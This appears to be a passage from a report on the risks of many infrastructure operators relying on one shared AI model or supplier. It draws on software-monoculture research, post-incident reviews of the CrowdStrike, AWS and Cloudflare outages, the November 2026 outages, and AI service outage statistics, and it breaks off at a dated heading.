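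The airline comparison explains why one airline standardises, but not why every airline should fly the same aircraft. If a defect grounds its fleet, an airline bears its own losses but not the full harm to a country whose airlines all stop flying on the same day. Each company's decision to standardise can therefore be sensible and still contribute to a national monoculture that nobody chose.

Companies mostly decided as Aucsmith expected. Three years after the warning, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* reported that businesses were betting that diversification would cost more than it was worth. According to Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, nearly every American company uses one operating system and one email server for the same reason, because this makes it cheaper to maintain systems, train staff and connect everything. This shows what variety costs a company,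 but not whether the wider benefit would justify that cost.

Schneier's second doubt was also about cost. He argued that running two systems takes more expertise than running one, although not twice as much, and that one system set up by experts is safer than two set up by people who know each less well.

His third doubt was that two systems provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America. Whether two providers are much better than one depends on how harm grows with the number of operators that fail at once. Suppose the twenty operators from the earlier example, whose shared provider fails on 0.2% of days, split equally between two independent providers that are just as reliable. If harm grows with the square of the number failing, the split halves the expected harm. But if the region can absorb only three failures at once, two providers are worse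 than one, because losing ten operators is still far too many and days with too many failures become twice as common.

### Configuration, technology and trust

In 2007, the US Air Force was planning to buy desktop computers with almost identical software and asked a group of experts whether this was wise. Birman and Schneider (2008) report in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* that the answer depends on the kind of attack.

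A configuration attack exploits a mistake in how someone set up a machine, such as an unchanged factory password. A monoculture helps prevent these attacks because experts can get one configuration right and copy it everywhere. If every machine is different, somebody will almost certainly set one up badly.

A technology attack exploits an error in the software itself. This is the kind that worried Geer, and a monoculture makes it worse.

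A trust attack exploits the access that one machine gives another. Computers inside an organisation often trust each other more than they trust outsiders, so an attacker who takes over one can use it to reach the rest. Variety then helps the attacker, because each kind of machine adds another possible way in. Suppose each kind independently has a 10% chance of having an exploitable flaw in a given year. A network with one kind has a 10% chance of containing such a flaw, while a network with five kinds has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If one flaw is enough to reach every machine, the varied network is about four times as likely to be fully compromised.

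Birman and Schneider recommended that the Air Force go ahead with the monoculture and add defences against technology attacks. They believed that configuration attacks were the most common, but the workshop had no data on this. They also expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the easy mistakes were gone, so the monoculture's main advantage might shrink as it eliminated those mistakes.

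The case for variety is stronger between infrastructure operators than within one. Two neighbouring water companies don't normally take commands from each other's computers. If they use different suppliers, an attacker who breaks into one company gains little at the other. But a single company that lets two different agents change its network gives an attacker two ways in.

The workshop also looked at monocultures that buyers may not notice. Every product that follows a common standard shares any flaw in the standard. Servers that share hardware rely on a layer of software to keep them apart, and an attacker who controls that layer controls them all. A hosted AI model that several agents use could be a similar hidden layer.

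### Copies of one program that differ inside

Automated diversity is meant to provide some of the benefits of variety without buying several products. An attacker can usually obtain the same program as the victims, study it for as long as necessary, and build an attack that relies on exactly where certain instructions sit in memory. If each customer's copy is arranged differently in memory, an attack that works on one should fail on most others.

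Larsen, Homescu and colleagues (2014), in *SoK*, survey ways to do this. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, often has to choose between equally good options. A diversifying compiler makes some of these choices at random. It can replace an instruction with an equivalent one, reorder instructions that don't affect each other, or insert instructions that do nothing. The copies behave identically for their users. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) stresses that such changes are made randomly, without human intervention. This answers much of Aucsmith's objection, since staff still learn one product and call one supplier.

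Software diversification is practical. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) cut the slowdown from 5% to about 1% by making fewer changes to the code that runs most often. Full diversification removed up to 99.95% of the code fragments that attackers could otherwise reuse. They also cut the time to build a new variant of Firefox from 101 minutes to 25, and suggest that an app store could send each customer a different copy.

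A simpler version, address space layout randomisation, was already in Windows Vista. It moves whole blocks of a program by a random distance. But an attacker who learns the position of one item in a block can work out the position of everything else in it, because it all moved by the same distance. Finer changes are harder to undo, although Larsen and colleagues describe an attack that reads the program's code as the program runs and then assembles a version of itself to fit.

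Automated diversity doesn't protect against bad passwords or misplaced trust between machines. It also can't correct a mistake in a program's specification, because every copy follows the same specification. After a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled computers worldwide, the Berkman Klein Center's *When monoculture leads to monofailure* (2024) promoted an essay by Ethan Zuckerman that revived the potato comparison. Differently arranged copies of CrowdStrike's program would probably have crashed too, because they would all have read the same faulty file.

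Birman and Schneider warn that even when the defence works, it often turns a takeover into a crash. That is worthwhile for an office computer holding secrets, but less useful to a grid company if the same attack crashes the control software at twenty sites, because the attacker has still interrupted service.

### When a better shared algorithm leaves everyone worse off

The security argument assumes that something eventually goes wrong, such as an attack or a bad update. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms hire from the same group of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked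 candidate still available.

A simple case with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are three candidates. One is excellent, and the other two are no better than hiring nobody. Each firm's staff put the excellent candidate first 60% of the time and last otherwise, and the two firms' mistakes are independent. The algorithm puts the excellent candidate first 80% of the time and last otherwise. Each firm then has the following chance of hiring that candidate:

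| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its staff | 42% | 36% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm improves its chances by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance, compared with 42% if both had relied on their own staff.

This happens because independent staff give the excellent candidate a second chance. Staff at both firms miss the candidate only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so one of the firms hires the candidate 84% of the time. With the shared algorithm, the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake, so the candidate is hired only 80% of the time. If the algorithm were right more than 84% of the time, sharing it would be better for both firms.

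Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen for any level of staff accuracy under two conditions. When two independent lists disagree about who is best, each list's top candidate must be better on average than its second. A firm that chooses second must also do better when the first firm chooses less accurately. These conditions hold in several standard models of ranking errors, but not all. In one well-known model, sharing makes no difference, and in another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better by using the same list as its competitor.

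The losses in their examples are mostly small. In one case with three candidates, the firms lose about 4% by sharing, and in a case with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related group of hiring markets and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there.

Most infrastructure work differs from this kind of hiring. Two power companies usually diagnose different faults on their own equipment. If a shared agent is right 80% of the time and their engineers 60%, both companies gain from using the agent, and neither gains at the other's expense. The result does apply when two parties examine the same fault, for example when two phone carriers trace a break in a cable they share, or when an operator asks for a second opinion on a repair. With these numbers, an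 agent followed by an independent engineer would find the fault 92% of the time, while running the agent twice would find it only 80% of the time if the agent repeated its mistakes.

### Hedden and Raghavan's defence of monoculture

Raghavan later co-wrote a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). It examines the objections to using one algorithm for decisions about people and concludes that doing so is less harmful than critics suppose.

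The best-known objection to firms sharing a hiring algorithm is that anyone it rejects will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is roughly fixed, and that when one firm hires its favourite candidate, the next has to choose someone else. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

This reply doesn't carry over to infrastructure, because the number of failures isn't fixed and a wrong repair in one network doesn't protect another from the same mistake. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their reply is weaker when one choice doesn't rule out another, as with film awards, where every jury could give its prize to the same actor. Similarly, twenty agents can all make the same bad repair.

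They also consider whether a single algorithm is easier to game, since applicants have only one target to study. They think this could go either way in hiring, because an applicant facing many algorithms might concentrate on gaming one. For an operator, the equivalent of the applicant is an attacker. An attacker can study one company's agent whoever supplies it, but gains much more from studying a shared agent if the aim is to disrupt many companies.

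Their reply about accuracy is more useful to operators. Several independent judgments can be more accurate than one, but a single system can combine them. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, firms made the best hires when they shared an average of all their separate estimates. They did nearly as well when each used its own estimate, and worse when they shared one ordinary estimate. A provider could similarly have several models diagnose each fault and combine their answers. That would cost more, and it would help only if the models made different mistakes and the provider was online.

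Hedden and Raghavan find the most persuasive objection to be that a monoculture may explore too little. They simulated people repeatedly choosing between two options and always picking the one with the better record so far. When everyone shared one record, a run of bad luck could make them all abandon the better option. Groups with separate records made this mistake less often. In infrastructure, if early restarts happen to go well, every agent might keep restarting a failing service and never learn that another repair lasts longer. They add that a little randomness, or a few users who ignore the recommendation, can provide enough exploration. Agents that vary in their choices, and engineers who sometimes overrule them, may provide that exploration without anyone planning it.

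### The five premises applied to an AI model

The first premise, that most operators run the same software, is harder to check for AI models than it was for Windows, partly because it is less clear which models should count as the same. A regulator could count copies of Windows and apply a 50% limit, but a model provider may offer several related models and change them often. Birman and Schneider found no principled way to measure diversity even for ordinary software.

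The second premise, that the software has unknown flaws, is probably stronger for AI models. When programmers find an error in Windows, they can usually identify and correct the faulty code. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and the mistake may not lie in any small group of them. The provider can train the model further or add a filter, then test it on examples. But passing those tests doesn't show that the model will handle a fault nobody thought to include.

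It is less certain that a flaw in one agent is a flaw in all. Operators give their agents different instructions, records, tools and permissions, much as Schneier's computers had different firewalls and settings. Permissions are the most reliable of these differences, since an agent without permission to open a circuit breaker can't open one by mistake. Different prompt wording is a weaker protection. It may change the model's answer, but the model may also misunderstand the fault however an operator describes it. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* traces a similar idea to Ammann and Knight's 1988 proposal of "data diversity", in which a program receives the same problem in several forms in the hope that at least one avoids the error.

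The same model can also give different answers to the same question, because most systems choose each word partly at random. This makes it less likely that every operator will get a wrong answer at once, but it helps very little when the model is consistently wrong. Suppose forty operators face the same fault and the model misdiagnoses it 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, about twelve operators will get a bad diagnosis, and there is almost no chance that all forty will. But if the model misdiagnoses the fault 99.9% of the time, there is a 96% chance that all forty will get a bad diagnosis.

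*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training several models on the same data. If a mistake depends on random choices made during training, the chance that every model makes it can fall exponentially as the number of models grows. But if the data contain no example of a case, all the models may fail on it, however many there are. For example, if a type of fault appears in one maintenance record in 10,000, a random set of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 46,000 records. Engineers also seldom see rare faults, so they may be slow to notice that the agent is wrong.

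The fourth premise, that one attack can reach everyone, applies differently to a hosted model. Slammer spread because thousands of owners had not installed a patch that was six months old. A model provider can fix its service for every customer at once, without waiting for any of them to act. A faulty fix can also reach every customer at once, unless the provider releases it to a few customers first (a staged rollout). Infrastructure operators who used to test patches before installing them can delay a model update only if the provider keeps the old version running.

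Variety may also cost less than it did with Windows, because an operator can sometimes change an agent's model while keeping the same tools and staff. But someone still has to test each model on the operator's own equipment, and instructions that work well with one may work badly with another. The benefit of variety is harder to judge than the cost, because it depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

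### One well-guarded supplier

The case for a single supplier is stronger for hosted AI models than it was for Windows. In 2003, Windows ran on hundreds of millions of computers, most of them looked after by amateurs, while a hosted model runs in a limited number of data centres with professional staff. Geer thought that owners could protect unique targets such as airport radar if they were willing to pay, and a model provider is closer to that kind of target than to a home computer.

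A large provider can employ specialists that a small water company could not afford. It can also see what happens across all its customers. If an agent's repair fails badly at one operator, the provider could block the same repair at the others, as Locasto and colleagues proposed for copies of a program. If forty operators each used a different supplier, they would have to discover the problem separately or rely on each other to report it.

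These advantages depend on the provider doing the work well, and customers have limited ways to check. Participants in the Air Force workshop were cautious about a similar concentration. Birman and Schneider noted that nobody had yet run hundreds of thousands of simple desktop machines from a few data centres, so little was known about the risks. Companies now have far more experience with large data centres, but much less with AI agents that make changes to infrastructure.

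Protecting the provider from intruders also doesn't help when the model consistently misdiagnoses a fault. Geer's standard for a unique target was that attacking it should cost more than the target is worth to the attacker. Each operator that joins a provider increases the provider's value as a target, so security that was adequate for ten operators may be inadequate for a thousand.

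## Outages of shared cloud and security software

AI agents are too new to infrastructure work to have much of an outage record. Cloud and security companies have supplied many operators for years, and three have published detailed reports on failures that hit many customers at once. No AI agent caused these failures, but they are still good evidence of how a shared supplier fails. The reports cover what broke much better than the effects on customers.

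### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers and monitors them for attacks. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early each time the computer starts. This lets it catch attacks that begin before other programs are running, but an error in that part can crash the whole computer.

Falcon received two kinds of update. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of the program to its own staff first, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files describing new attack techniques skipped these steps because CrowdStrike wanted to respond to new threats quickly and regarded the files as data rather than code.

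At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released one of these files with a fault in it. According to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file's rules could refer to 21 pieces of information about activity on the computer, but the program supplied only 20. When a rule referred to the 21st, the program read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

The miscount had been in the program since February. Nobody noticed because the 12 automated test cases and the four sets of rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April all had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches any value, so the program never tried to read the 21st one. A separate program checked the July file, but it was designed for 21 values and also missed the fault.

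CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed millions of Windows computers. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banks and healthcare among the services affected. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others kept crashing on restart, so staff had to delete the file from them one at a time. About 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online by July 29, ten days later.

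### AWS, October 2025

AWS groups its data centres into regions that are meant to fail independently. The most popular region, US-EAST-1, is in Northern Virginia. Many customers there, and many of AWS's own services, use a database called DynamoDB. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's address book, and gets back the addresses of machines that can handle the request.

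AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the automated system that keeps those addresses up to date. A component called the Planner regularly draws up a new plan, which is a list of machines to use. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, so that the work can continue if one copy fails. Late on October 19, 2025, the copies got in each other's way:

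1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor finally applied its old plan, which replaced the newer one.
4. The other Enactor, clearing out old plans, deleted the one now in use.

DynamoDB's entry in the address book was then empty. This was a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which process finishes first. Tests easily miss such flaws because they appear only when the timing is unlucky. The deletion also stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They found the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after the failure began.

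The outage lasted almost twelve more hours. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, uses DynamoDB when it checks on its physical servers. While the database was unreachable, many of the servers' registrations lapsed. When DynamoDB returned, EC2 tried to re-register them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited new requests, restarted parts of the system and had every server registered by 5:28 a.m.

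EC2 then started new machines faster than it could connect them to the network. Automatic health checks marked the unconnected machines as broken, removed them, and put them back when a later check succeeded. These repeated changes overloaded the health checks and triggered an automatic switch to backups, called a failover, which took working machines out of service. Engineers turned off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., and the main disruption ended at 2:20 p.m.

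SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT, Disney+, Snapchat, Venmo and Perplexity among the services that users could not reach, and heise online's *AWS Outage* adds the messaging app Signal. ChatGPT and Perplexity are AI services, so an AI product can fail because of an outage at a cloud provider its users did not choose. Virtual machines that were already running stayed up, which spared customers who did not need DynamoDB or new machines.

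### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its filters is a machine learning model that estimates whether each request comes from a person or a bot. Every five minutes, a database query produces a file listing the traits the model uses, and Cloudflare sends it to its entire network.

Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers changed a database's permissions at 11:05 UTC on November 18 as part of security work. The change let a query see a second set of tables, so the file it produced listed many traits more than once. The software on Cloudflare's servers had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software stopped with an error instead of ignoring the file. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which doesn't quite explain how about 60 traits became more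 than 200. Cloudflare had trusted the file because its own systems produced it, and has since promised to check such files as strictly as it checks data from users.

Customers' websites began returning errors between 11:20 and 11:28. The engineers had been changing the database one part at a time, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part ran the query. The whole network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, coincidentally went down at the same time, and this made some engineers more confident that they were under attack.

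Engineers took about three hours to identify the file as the cause. They stopped producing new files, sent out an old one and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30 and everything was working by 17:06. CyberInsider (2025) reports that the outage disrupted thousands of websites and services, including X.

Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash when it received the same bad file. It gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots also blocked real people. Traffic kept moving for these customers, but they shared an error that was harder to see than the loss of service other customers had.

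### Pushed changes and central services

How quickly customers recover from an outage depends partly on whether the fault is in the provider's central service or on their own computers. AWS's customers ran programs that had to call a central service, DynamoDB. Once AWS restored DynamoDB's addresses, customers could reconnect within about 15 minutes without repairing anything themselves. CrowdStrike corrected its mistake faster than AWS did, but it had already pushed the faulty change to its customers' computers, which left them with days of repair work.

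Software that receives pushed updates can keep working when its supplier goes offline. If CrowdStrike's servers had stopped for a day, its customers' computers would have kept running with the previous day's files. DynamoDB's customers did not have this protection because their programs needed a response from the service for every request.

Cloudflare's customers relied on a central service, which failed because Cloudflare had pushed a file to all its own servers. A hosted AI model could fail in the same way, since agents call the model over the internet and the provider pushes new versions and filters to the machines that run it. Restoring the previous version would fix the service, but any bad repairs that agents had already made would remain, just as CrowdStrike's file remained on crashed computers after the company withdrew it.

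The automation that contributed to all three outages followed fixed rules. Deleting old plans and removing machines that fail a health check are both sensible rules. AWS's engineers spent part of the day switching such rules off, and AWS later disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. AWS ran three Enactors for safety, but the fault came from two of them working at once.

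It is unclear whether an AI agent would have done better. It might have noticed that it was about to delete the plan in use. But an agent that looks for similar past incidents would have found little to help with EC2's registration problem, which AWS's own engineers had no procedure for.

### Staged rollout, rollback and separate regions

Engineers call the first small group in a staged rollout the canary. With automatic rollback, a monitoring system checks for problems such as crashes or errors and, if it finds any, restores the previous version without waiting for a person. Separation into regions means running several copies of a service that share as little as possible, so that a fault in one copy does not spread to the others.

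| | Staged rollout | Automatic rollback | Separate regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Would have prevented most of the harm | Would have stopped the spread but not revived crashed computers | Little help unless regions received the file at different times |
| AWS | Little help | Little help | Limited the harm, with some leaks |
| Cloudflare | Would have helped if it covered the file | Would probably have shortened the outage | Would have helped if each region had its own file |

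A staged release would have worked best in the CrowdStrike outage because the damage was quick and obvious. If the file had gone to 1% of computers first, their crashes would have shown up within minutes, and the other 99% would never have received it. CrowdStrike has since added canary tests and now releases these files to gradually larger groups, with a waiting period after each. It also lets customers decide when and where to install them. An operator of critical infrastructure might reasonably choose to go last, but if every customer did the same, none would install a file early enough to expose a fault before it reached the others.

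Cloudflare was rolling out its database change in stages, but it did not stage the release of the file that the database produced, so the change affected another system immediately. A model provider could make the same mistake by testing a new model gradually but sending a new filter to every customer at once.

Rollback only works if the system can identify what to restore. Cloudflare's automated tests detected trouble by 11:31, but restoring an earlier file would have fixed it only until the next bad file arrived, within five minutes, unless something also stopped new files. The change that caused the trouble was in a different system. The AWS fault was itself a kind of accidental rollback, in which an old plan replaced a newer one.

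Neither measure would have done much about the AWS flaw, because the flaw was already in place and needed unlucky timing to appear. Separation into regions did help. DynamoDB kept working outside Northern Virginia, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could use them, although updates to and from Northern Virginia lagged. But some customers in other regions still could not sign in to AWS's management website. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region also lost one way of running queries on Redshift, an AWS database for analysing data, because Redshift was checking their identities in Northern Virginia.

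Operating in two regions means paying for spare machines and keeping two copies of the data in sync. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage restarted a debate among engineers about whether to do this or leave public clouds altogether. Operating in two regions is easier to justify for an emergency call system than for a shopping site.

### When a security fix is urgent

These safeguards slow updates down, and attackers may use the delay. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had both built their fast routes to keep up with new attacks and new bots. Waiting two hours between groups does almost no harm when the update is a new colour scheme, but it could be damaging when the update fixes a flaw that criminals are already exploiting.

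A rough calculation helps show when staging is worthwhile. Suppose it delays a fix by two hours, and one fix in a thousand would crash every computer that installs it. If a crash and a break-in do equal harm, staging does less harm overall unless attackers are breaking into more than about one unprotected computer in 2,000 every hour. A fast worm easily exceeds that rate, but most attacks are slower. Including the extra harm of many computers crashing on the same day would strengthen the case for staging, but an intruder in a control system could do far more harm than a crash, which would weaken it.

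A first stage of only ten minutes, rather than hours, would probably have caught CrowdStrike's file. But a supplier under pressure may skip even that. ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on December 5, 2025, less than three weeks after the first. Cloudflare was hurrying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and it made one change through a system that reached its whole network within seconds.

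Rolling back a security fix also reopens the vulnerability just after the fix has drawn attention to it. An operator may then have to choose between a system that crashes and one that attackers know how to enter.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large American organisations had outages within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists disruptions at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. The companies also reported no evidence of a link or a cyberattack.

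| Date | What failed | Reported cause | Reported link to flaws found by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft 365 | A dormant defect and heavy traffic | None |
| November 13 | US air traffic network | Incompatible routers | None |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug | Yes, mostly from unnamed sources |
| November 17 | Apple's online services | An internal update | None |
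| November 17 | An NSA classified network | Routine maintenance | Yes, from a named official |

Microsoft (2026) dates its outage to November 12, while Grantham-Philips and colleagues date it to November 11. Microsoft blames a defect in the Windows servers that route email traffic. At the time, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from its Teams chat service had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the servers should have coped with the load, but the defect made them stop responding. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) describes a cascade that hit more than 80% of the affected servers. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the outage reached 74 countries. A staged rollout of the July fix would probably have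 missed the defect, since it did no visible harm until November.

The air traffic failure began at about 3:30 p.m. on November 13 and spread instability to 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days. L3Harris, the contractor responsible for the network, found that two types of router could not work together. *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the trouble started with one new router at a remote site. L3Harris said that moving one circuit from copper wire to fibre made the problem worse, and that the routers flooded the network with messages (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief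 grilling*).

That explanation may change. EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said that investigators had not reached a final conclusion. Burke's *‘Incompatibility Between Two Different Network Routers’ Caused FAA Air Ground-Stop Network Shutdown* (2026) reports that the equipment maker HPE says its device at the site worked exactly as configured. If L3Harris is right, though, the failure came from mixing different types of router. A network with only one type could not have had this problem, although it would have been more exposed to a flaw in that type.

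### Common cause or coincidence

The likelihood of five serious outages falling in one week by chance depends on how often they normally happen. Suppose there are 100 organisations whose outages would make national news, and each has one every two years on average, at random times. That makes 50 a year, or about one a week. The chance that at least five will fall within some seven-day period during a given year is then roughly 40%. If each organisation has one every four years instead, the chance drops to about 3%.

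Nobody seems to have a reliable count of such outages, so the timing alone can't settle the question. Air traffic systems also fail outside such clusters. The FAA halted departures nationwide in January 2023 after its system for sending safety notices to pilots failed (WYSU, *Domestic flight departures resume after FAA restores its safety system*, 2023). In August 2026 it paused flights in the airspace around Minneapolis after an equipment failure (de Vries, *An FAA Equipment Outage and Northeast Storms Grounded Over 1,000 US Flights*, 2026). The press also pays more attention to outages once a few have happened, so Marriott's sign-in problems on November 17 might not have made national news in a quieter week.

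A better test for a common cause is to look for something the failed systems share. In the AWS outage, the services that failed first all needed DynamoDB, and many of them recovered when its addresses returned. The November 2026 outages had different reported causes in different equipment, started on different days and ended separately. No known supplier or component connects all five. A single direct cause is therefore unlikely, though investigators who each examine only their own organisation could miss a connection. It is also easy to infer a connection that doesn't exist, as Cloudflare's engineers did with the status page.

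*Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Homeland Security secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News he believed "the SI", meaning superintelligence, was responsible. The organisations' own explanations do not support this, and Microsoft ruled out AI and agents as the source of its outage.

### Hurried patching

A weaker common cause is more plausible, which is that organisations are rushing to install fixes because AI models have been finding security flaws much faster than people did. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its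 own staff, to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

Installing more fixes raises the chance of an outage, even if the quality of each fix stays the same. If each fix had a one in 10,000 chance of causing an outage, an organisation that installed 170 in a month would have a 1.7% chance of at least one outage from them. With 1,400 fixes, the chance would be 13%. The quality of fixes may also fall. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that organisations don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers quickly exploit known flaws.

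The evidence that this contributed to the November outages is strongest for the NSA. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some NSA systems did not come back up after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. For the banks, the claim comes from a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner and from three unnamed people who described private talks with Congress to the Washington Sun. *AI May Be Breaking Everything Because It’s Finding Too Many Things* (Gil, 2026) quotes a congressional official who said that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle. JPMorgan Chase itself mentioned only a software bug, which a patch could have introduced or exposed. Microsoft's defect came from a fix it began installing in July, but the company hasn't said what the fix was for.

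Hurried patching would therefore explain one or two of the five outages, and perhaps a general rise over several months, but not why all five happened in the same week. Comparing operators' outage records with their records of recent installations would test this explanation better than the outage dates do.

If the link is real, a model provider can affect operators who are not its customers. When its model finds a flaw in software that thousands of them run, they all have to install a fix at about the same time. Leaving the flaw alone could be worse, and Steinhauer compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. He expects the number of fixes to peak and then fall as the industry works through the old flaws. That seems reasonable for existing software, but less certain if better models keep finding subtler flaws or programmers keep adding new ones.

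Cloudflare has argued that the design of the system around a flaw matters more than how quickly someone patches it. If a water company's billing server can't send commands to its pumps, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the server still can't reach the pumps. The company then has time to test the fix on one server overnight before installing it on the rest.

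## What happens when a model provider fails, changes its model or withdraws it

An operator can lose the use of an AI model because the model stops responding, its responses get worse, or the provider withdraws it. Outages get most of the attention because they are the easiest to see, but the other two problems can last much longer.

### Counting outages

The most widely reported figures come from Ookla, which measures internet services. It analysed 3.72 million American reports made over 471 days between January 2025 and April 2026 on Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. Ookla counted a day of major disruption whenever a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. *AI risk surface has shifted* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had 6 such days in the first quarter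 of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

These totals add up the four services, so a day on which two of them had trouble counts twice. Claude accounts for 39 of the 51, but the method sets a low threshold for it. Almost nobody reported problems with Claude before mid-July 2025, so about 195 of the 471 days used to calculate its median had almost no reports. A service with such a low median could pass ten times that level just by gaining users, even if it was as reliable as before. The other three services had a combined 12 days of major disruption in early 2026, compared with 6 for all four a year earlier, which is still an increase but a much smaller one. IEEE ComSoc presents the study as showing that AI platforms have become less reliable, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

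ChatGPT had the largest single spikes in reports, including about 68,000 on December 2, 2025, but its typical daily number was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier.

User reports also don't measure uptime or how long an outage lasted, as NoCode.tech's *User-reported AI disruptions surged 85% in a year* points out. Most come from people using a chat website or an app, but agents reach a model through an API, a connection for other software. Either the API or the website can fail while the other keeps working.

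According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, OpenAI reported 99.64% uptime for ChatGPT over 90 days and Anthropic reported 99.4% for claude.ai, which means about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If an agent's model were equally reliable and alarms came at random times, the model would be unavailable for about one alarm in 280 at ChatGPT's rate, or one in 170 at claude.ai's. Comparing the two companies by these figures is risky. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report* (2026) warns that each provider has its own rules for reporting incidents, so a longer list of incidents may only mean that a company is more open.

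### What breaks at a provider

OpenAI's written explanations of its 2026 outages mostly describe problems in the systems around the model. On March 4, an internal scheduler carried out a large batch of queued actions at once, which for half an hour reduced the capacity available to run models (OpenAI, 2026). On June 2, a new configuration made an internal service keep opening connections to a system shared with other services. OpenAI reports that Codex, its coding agent, then rejected valid requests with a message that normally means the customer has sent too many. Software that receives this message usually waits and tries again, so it might not switch to a backup.

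Three more outages occurred within one week in July. On July 19, maintenance by a cloud company reduced capacity in one region, and OpenAI needed about an hour to restore service. The outage on July 23 lasted nearly seven hours. OpenAI traces it to an infrastructure provider whose maintenance system removed network routes from more equipment than intended. Service had begun to recover when that provider's automatic defence against floods of malicious traffic started blocking legitimate traffic in other regions. BTW Media counts 18 affected components across the API, ChatGPT and Codex, but notes that the count doesn't measure how many customers had trouble. OpenAI did not name the infrastructure provider, so customers could not check whether their backups depended on it.

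Two days later, a faulty configuration stopped people from signing in. According to OpenAI, engineers removed it within an hour, but a bug in the deployment system let an automated process reinstall it about an hour and a half later. This outage also affected ChatGPT, the API and Codex together. An operator that kept Codex as a backup for an agent built on OpenAI's API would probably have lost both.

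### September 3, 2026

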